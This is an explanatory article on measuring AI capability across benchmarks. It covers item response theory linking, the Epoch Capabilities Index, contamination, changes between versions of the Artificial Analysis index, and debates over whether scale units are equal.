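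When a rerun is impossible, anyone quoting a score should at least give the version and the date. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka publishes the date of each data pull, and his software checks the index version before updating a score.

### Linking two tests

Linking uses something that different tests have in common to put their scores on one scale. A designer can include some old items in the new test or run some of the same models on both tests. AI benchmarks rarely share items, so most linking between them relies on shared models.

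Percentages make a poor common scale because the same improvement can look large on one test and small on another. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, instead gives each model an ability and each item a difficulty, and relates them by a formula:

success = σ(a(ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The slope, a, controls how quickly that chance rises with ability. With a = 1, two models would score as follows on an easy test and a hard one:

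| | Test of difficulty 0 | Test of difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, ability 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Model B, ability 4 | 98% | 73% |

The step from A to B looks like 10 points on the easy test and 46 on the hard one.

Linking uses the scores to work out how hard each test is and how able each model is. Suppose A and B took the easy test years ago, and only B and a new model, C, have taken the hard one. The zero point is arbitrary, so we can set the easy test's difficulty at 0. B scored 98% on the easy test, which puts its ability 4 units above that test's difficulty, and 73% on the hard test, which puts its ability 1 unit above that one's. The hard test is therefore 3 units harder. If C scores 88% on the hard test, its ability is 2 units above that test's difficulty, or 5. A's ability is 2, so C is 3 units ahead of A, even though they have never taken the same test.

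The comparison in this example depends entirely on B, and B's score of 98% gives an imprecise estimate of its ability. If the easy test has 500 items, the 95% interval for that score runs from about 97% to 99%, which corresponds to abilities from 3.5 to 4.6. Any error in the estimate for B carries over to the estimate for C. Several models with middling scores on both tests would link the tests much more reliably, so designers should run the new test before the old one saturates.

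### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied this formula to whole benchmarks. It treated each benchmark as a single item and used a model's average score on it as the chance of success. Results on individual questions would have been more informative, but for many benchmarks nobody has published them.

Their data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because such a model does little to link the benchmarks to one another. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own runs under consistent conditions, and others came from outside sources that used various harnesses.

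A program then searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty on large values. The data alone can't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The abilities of the best models rose fairly steadily over time, by about 0.55 units a year, even though the program didn't use release dates.

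To validate the scale, Ho and colleagues first compared predicted and actual scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. This is a fairly weak check, because the program had already used the same scores to estimate the abilities.

A comparison with METR's time horizons is more convincing. Ho and colleagues fit a line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models METR had tested, then used it to predict the horizons of the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond scores alone and 62% for the median benchmark. Some agreement was almost guaranteed because newer models tend to do better on any measure, but this trend doesn't explain why the combined scale predicted better than most single tests.

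The method still has weaknesses that its designers acknowledge. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any information. The program also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. If every model scores close to zero on a test, the data can show that the test is hard but not how hard it is.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the index now covers 41 benchmarks and uses a Bayesian method that also estimates uncertainty. Its units are different, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a rough plan to keep those values as Epoch AI adds benchmarks.

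Anthropic extended Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, even though the method is nearly the same. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a test of computer science research, puts agents and individual tasks on one scale, with the model Kimi K2.7 at zero. That scale ranked the agents almost exactly as their pass rates did. Item response models are much more useful when the language models being compared have taken different tests.

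### Can one number describe a model?

The formula gives each model a single ability, so it works well only if models that are better at one kind of task also tend to be better at others. Krakauer tested this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. For 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, this sum captured 90% of the variation. The usual figure for sets of mental tests taken by people is 40 to 60%.

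Part of that 90% reflects only the passage of time, since developers improved models on all the benchmarks over the same period. When Krakauer removed the time trend from each benchmark and repeated the analysis, the figure fell to 77%, and all ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated. So a model that scored well for its date on one benchmark tended to do so on the others.

The single number may be getting less adequate. On a set of four benchmarks, it captured 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models released after that, when developers had begun to train models to reason at length. Krakauer interprets this as growing specialisation, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. Some of the benchmarks were also close to saturation by then, and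 when scores differ by only a point or two, chance makes up more of the difference and the correlations weaken. If all the models are analysed together, as they are in Epoch AI's index, the figure stays above 90% throughout. One number therefore seems reasonable for summarising several years of progress, but riskier for comparing this year's best models.

Ho and colleagues' data clearly show some specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Another analysis they cite found a second component, called "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. When each model gets only one ability score, the effect of such a profile on that score depends on the mix of benchmarks. If Epoch AI added five coding tests, the scores of existing Claude models would probably rise.

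*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four abilities instead of one. This suits specialised models better, and it helps with tests that are trivial for people but hard for models, because such tests have no sensible place on a single scale of difficulty. But estimating four abilities takes more data than estimating one, and the average model in Ho and colleagues' collection had only about seven scores.

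### When a test gets easier for some models

Linking also assumes that a test's difficulty stays the same. Contamination breaks this assumption, because a leaked test is easier for the models that trained on it.

Suppose a new model with an ability of 4 takes an old test with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1. It should score 73%. If leaked answers make the test as easy for it as one of difficulty 2, it scores 88%, and the formula gives it an ability of 5. The model then scores 50% on a new, secret test, so the link sets that test's difficulty at 5, when it is really 4. Every later model that takes the secret test will get an ability estimate one unit too high, and progress since the old models will look faster than it was, even though the secret test never leaked.

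Items shared between versions to link their scores are especially likely to leak, because they have to stay the same and so are in use for longer. Designers can keep these items secret and check whether new models do unexpectedly well on some of them compared with the rest, but this check won't work if all of them leak together.

Correcting a benchmark's errors also changes its difficulty. FrontierMath's hardest tier became easier when Epoch AI corrected it, so the old and new versions need separate difficulty estimates, as if they were different benchmarks. A benchmark also needs a separate estimate when a new harness or judge noticeably changes its scores.

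### An average whose parts are replaced

Artificial Analysis computes its index as a weighted average of test scores, without estimating difficulty, and replaces the tests as they saturate. If a model scored 90% on a test with a weight of 10% and scores 20% on a replacement with the same weight, the model's index falls by 7 points.

Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis benchmark, released in January 2026, removed three tests, including MMLU-Pro and the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 90% on MMLU-Pro and GPT-5.2 scored 97% on the mathematics exam. The replacement tests were much harder. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*, the top score fell from 73 to 50, with GPT-5.2 at 50, Claude Opus 4.5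 at 49 and Gemini 3 Pro at 48.

Eight more versions came out by the end of November. In June, version 4.1 moved weight towards long tasks that require tools and dropped a saturated instruction-following test. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded several judge models and updated one test's grader, and scores rose slightly because the grading was more robust. In September, version 4.2 removed GPQA Diamond and doubled the weight of private, held-out material to 40%. In October, version 5.0 raised the weight of private questions and held-out answers to 60%.

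The leading score was 73 at the end of 2025, 50 in January, 60 in June, 63 in August and 59 in late October. Models improved enormously over that period, but without the version numbers, the scores look like a year of slight decline.

Artificial Analysis tries to limit the disruption. It held back updates for a while to keep the index stable through several major model launches, and it freezes some results. AA-Briefcase, the test built around business projects, produces Elo ratings from head-to-head comparisons, so adding a new model can shift the other models' ratings. Artificial Analysis therefore fixes each model's rating for the index when it adds the model, then converts it to a score with the formula (rating − 500)/2000. A rating of 1500 counts as 50%, and 200 extra rating points add 1.5 points to the index. Frozen ratings from different months still aren't fully equivalent if the judges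 change in between, as they did in September.

An average like this suits someone choosing a model today, because the tests are current and anyone can see what goes into it. It is a poor way to track progress over several years, which linking is designed to do.

### Why did Kimi K3.1 Pro fall?

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the index in fourth place in October 2026. Within about a week, it dropped to ninth because the index changed to version 5.0. Pearl (2026) reports in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* that the gap between the best open-weights model and the best closed one grew from 3 points to 12.

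One explanation is that Moonshot had fitted the model to public tests, deliberately or not, so it did worse on private ones. The model's score had also dropped by about 16 points when testers altered the public coding tasks in DeepSWE, which supports this explanation. However, its predecessor, Kimi K3, did very well on private tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) rates it at 1543 on the fully private AA-Briefcase, second only to Claude Fable 5 at 1574. By the published weights, private material already made up about 45% of the index when Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth, so the rise to 60% is fairly modest.

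What the index measures changed at the same time. At least half of version 5.0's weight is on tests that were new or in a new form, including FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, at 15% each. Pearl quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who believes that American models are ahead in mathematics and science because Chinese laboratories haven't made these a priority. That is plausible, but tests with a lot of science rose only from about 30% of the weight to 35%, if we count Humanity's Last Exam and SciCode. Hsu's explanation therefore works only if the new science tests separate the models better than the old ones did.

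Chance probably explains some of the lost places, but not the 9-point growth in the gap. For a model that scores about 50% on every test, the choice of items gives the version 5.0 score a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so models within about 3 points of each other could easily swap places. This estimate leaves out AA-Briefcase, whose ratings need a different calculation.

Scores on the tests that were private in both versions can help separate overfitting from a change of construct, which the rankings alone can't do. If Kimi's public scores were inflated, it should have trailed the other leading models on those private tests even when it ranked fourth overall. If it kept up on them and then fell behind on the new science and coding tests, the change of construct is the better explanation.

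### Is a point always worth the same?

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that nobody has grounds for saying that a rise from 130 to 140 on Epoch AI's index is the same amount of progress as a rise from 140 to 150, and that the same problem applies to every other measure of AI capability. No one has shown that points on these scales are equal units in the way that degrees Celsius are. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* had earlier made a similar point about FrontierMath. A model that solves half the problems is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but the scores don't show how much better.

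In Epoch AI's index, the formula determines the size of a unit. On the logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% is one unit, and so is going from 88% to 95%. With a straight line, the first step would be about three times as large as the second. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues tried a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100%, and that the two versions fitted the data almost equally well, explaining 86 to 87% of the variation. We therefore can't tell from the data which spacing is right. Lewis considers this a minor problem in practice because the overall picture would look much the same with either curve.

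A more serious objection is that designers write benchmarks to separate current models. If real progress slowed by half while new benchmarks became twice as sensitive to small differences, scores would keep rising as fast as before. The slopes in the formula are meant to correct for this, but they work reliably only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape.

One of the index's best-known results, from Ho and colleagues, is that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the new reasoning models were particularly good at, so the apparent acceleration could come partly from the change in tests. Lewis calls the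 evidence "far from conclusive", since the same pattern would appear if the slopes had correctly accounted for differences between benchmarks and progress really had sped up.

METR's time scale has natural units, but Lewis doubts that they are units of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier advances combined.

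Designers could try to get equal units by assembling items that all have the same slope. One extra unit of ability would then multiply the odds of success by the same amount on every item, easy or hard (about 2.7 when the slope is 1). Lewis accepts this but answers that the units would then measure, for example, success at answering mathematics questions, which may not be proportional to mathematical ability.

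The best reply to Lewis is that many useful comparisons don't need equal units. Ranking models doesn't require them, and Lewis concedes that the order usually stays the same. Measuring a gap in time doesn't require them either. If a model released in October matches the best score from July, it is three months behind, even if the scale is stretched. People can also check predictions made from an index value. Epoch AI converts each value into an expected score on each benchmark, so a company could look up how a rise from 140 to 150 would change the expected scores on the tests it cares about.

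Another option is to tie the scale to something outside it. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does this with the time humans take to complete tasks, and that the Lexile scale for reading did something similar earlier. Epoch AI gave up such an anchor to combine many more benchmarks. An anchor makes the numbers easier to understand, but it doesn't guarantee that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability, as the two Opus models show.

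Conclusions also tend to hold when researchers switch scales. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimated how fast advances at the frontier erode demand for existing models, using both Epoch AI's index and a measure built from different benchmarks. The two measures had a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions, and the estimated rates differed by 3%. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers portray AI capabilities, rechecked its main results with two other scales, and their direction did not change. This agreement supports the conclusions more than the units, because designers wrote all these benchmarks with the same generations of models in mind and the scales could share a distortion.

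Claims about acceleration remain the most vulnerable, because they compare the sizes of steps at different points on the scale. They are also hard to establish statistically. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress at a constant speed, their method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A researcher could check the 2024 acceleration by refitting the index with only the benchmarks from before 2024, then with only the later ones, to see whether it appears in both. Lewis didn't try this, because the scores are already so sparse that a real acceleration could disappear in the noise.
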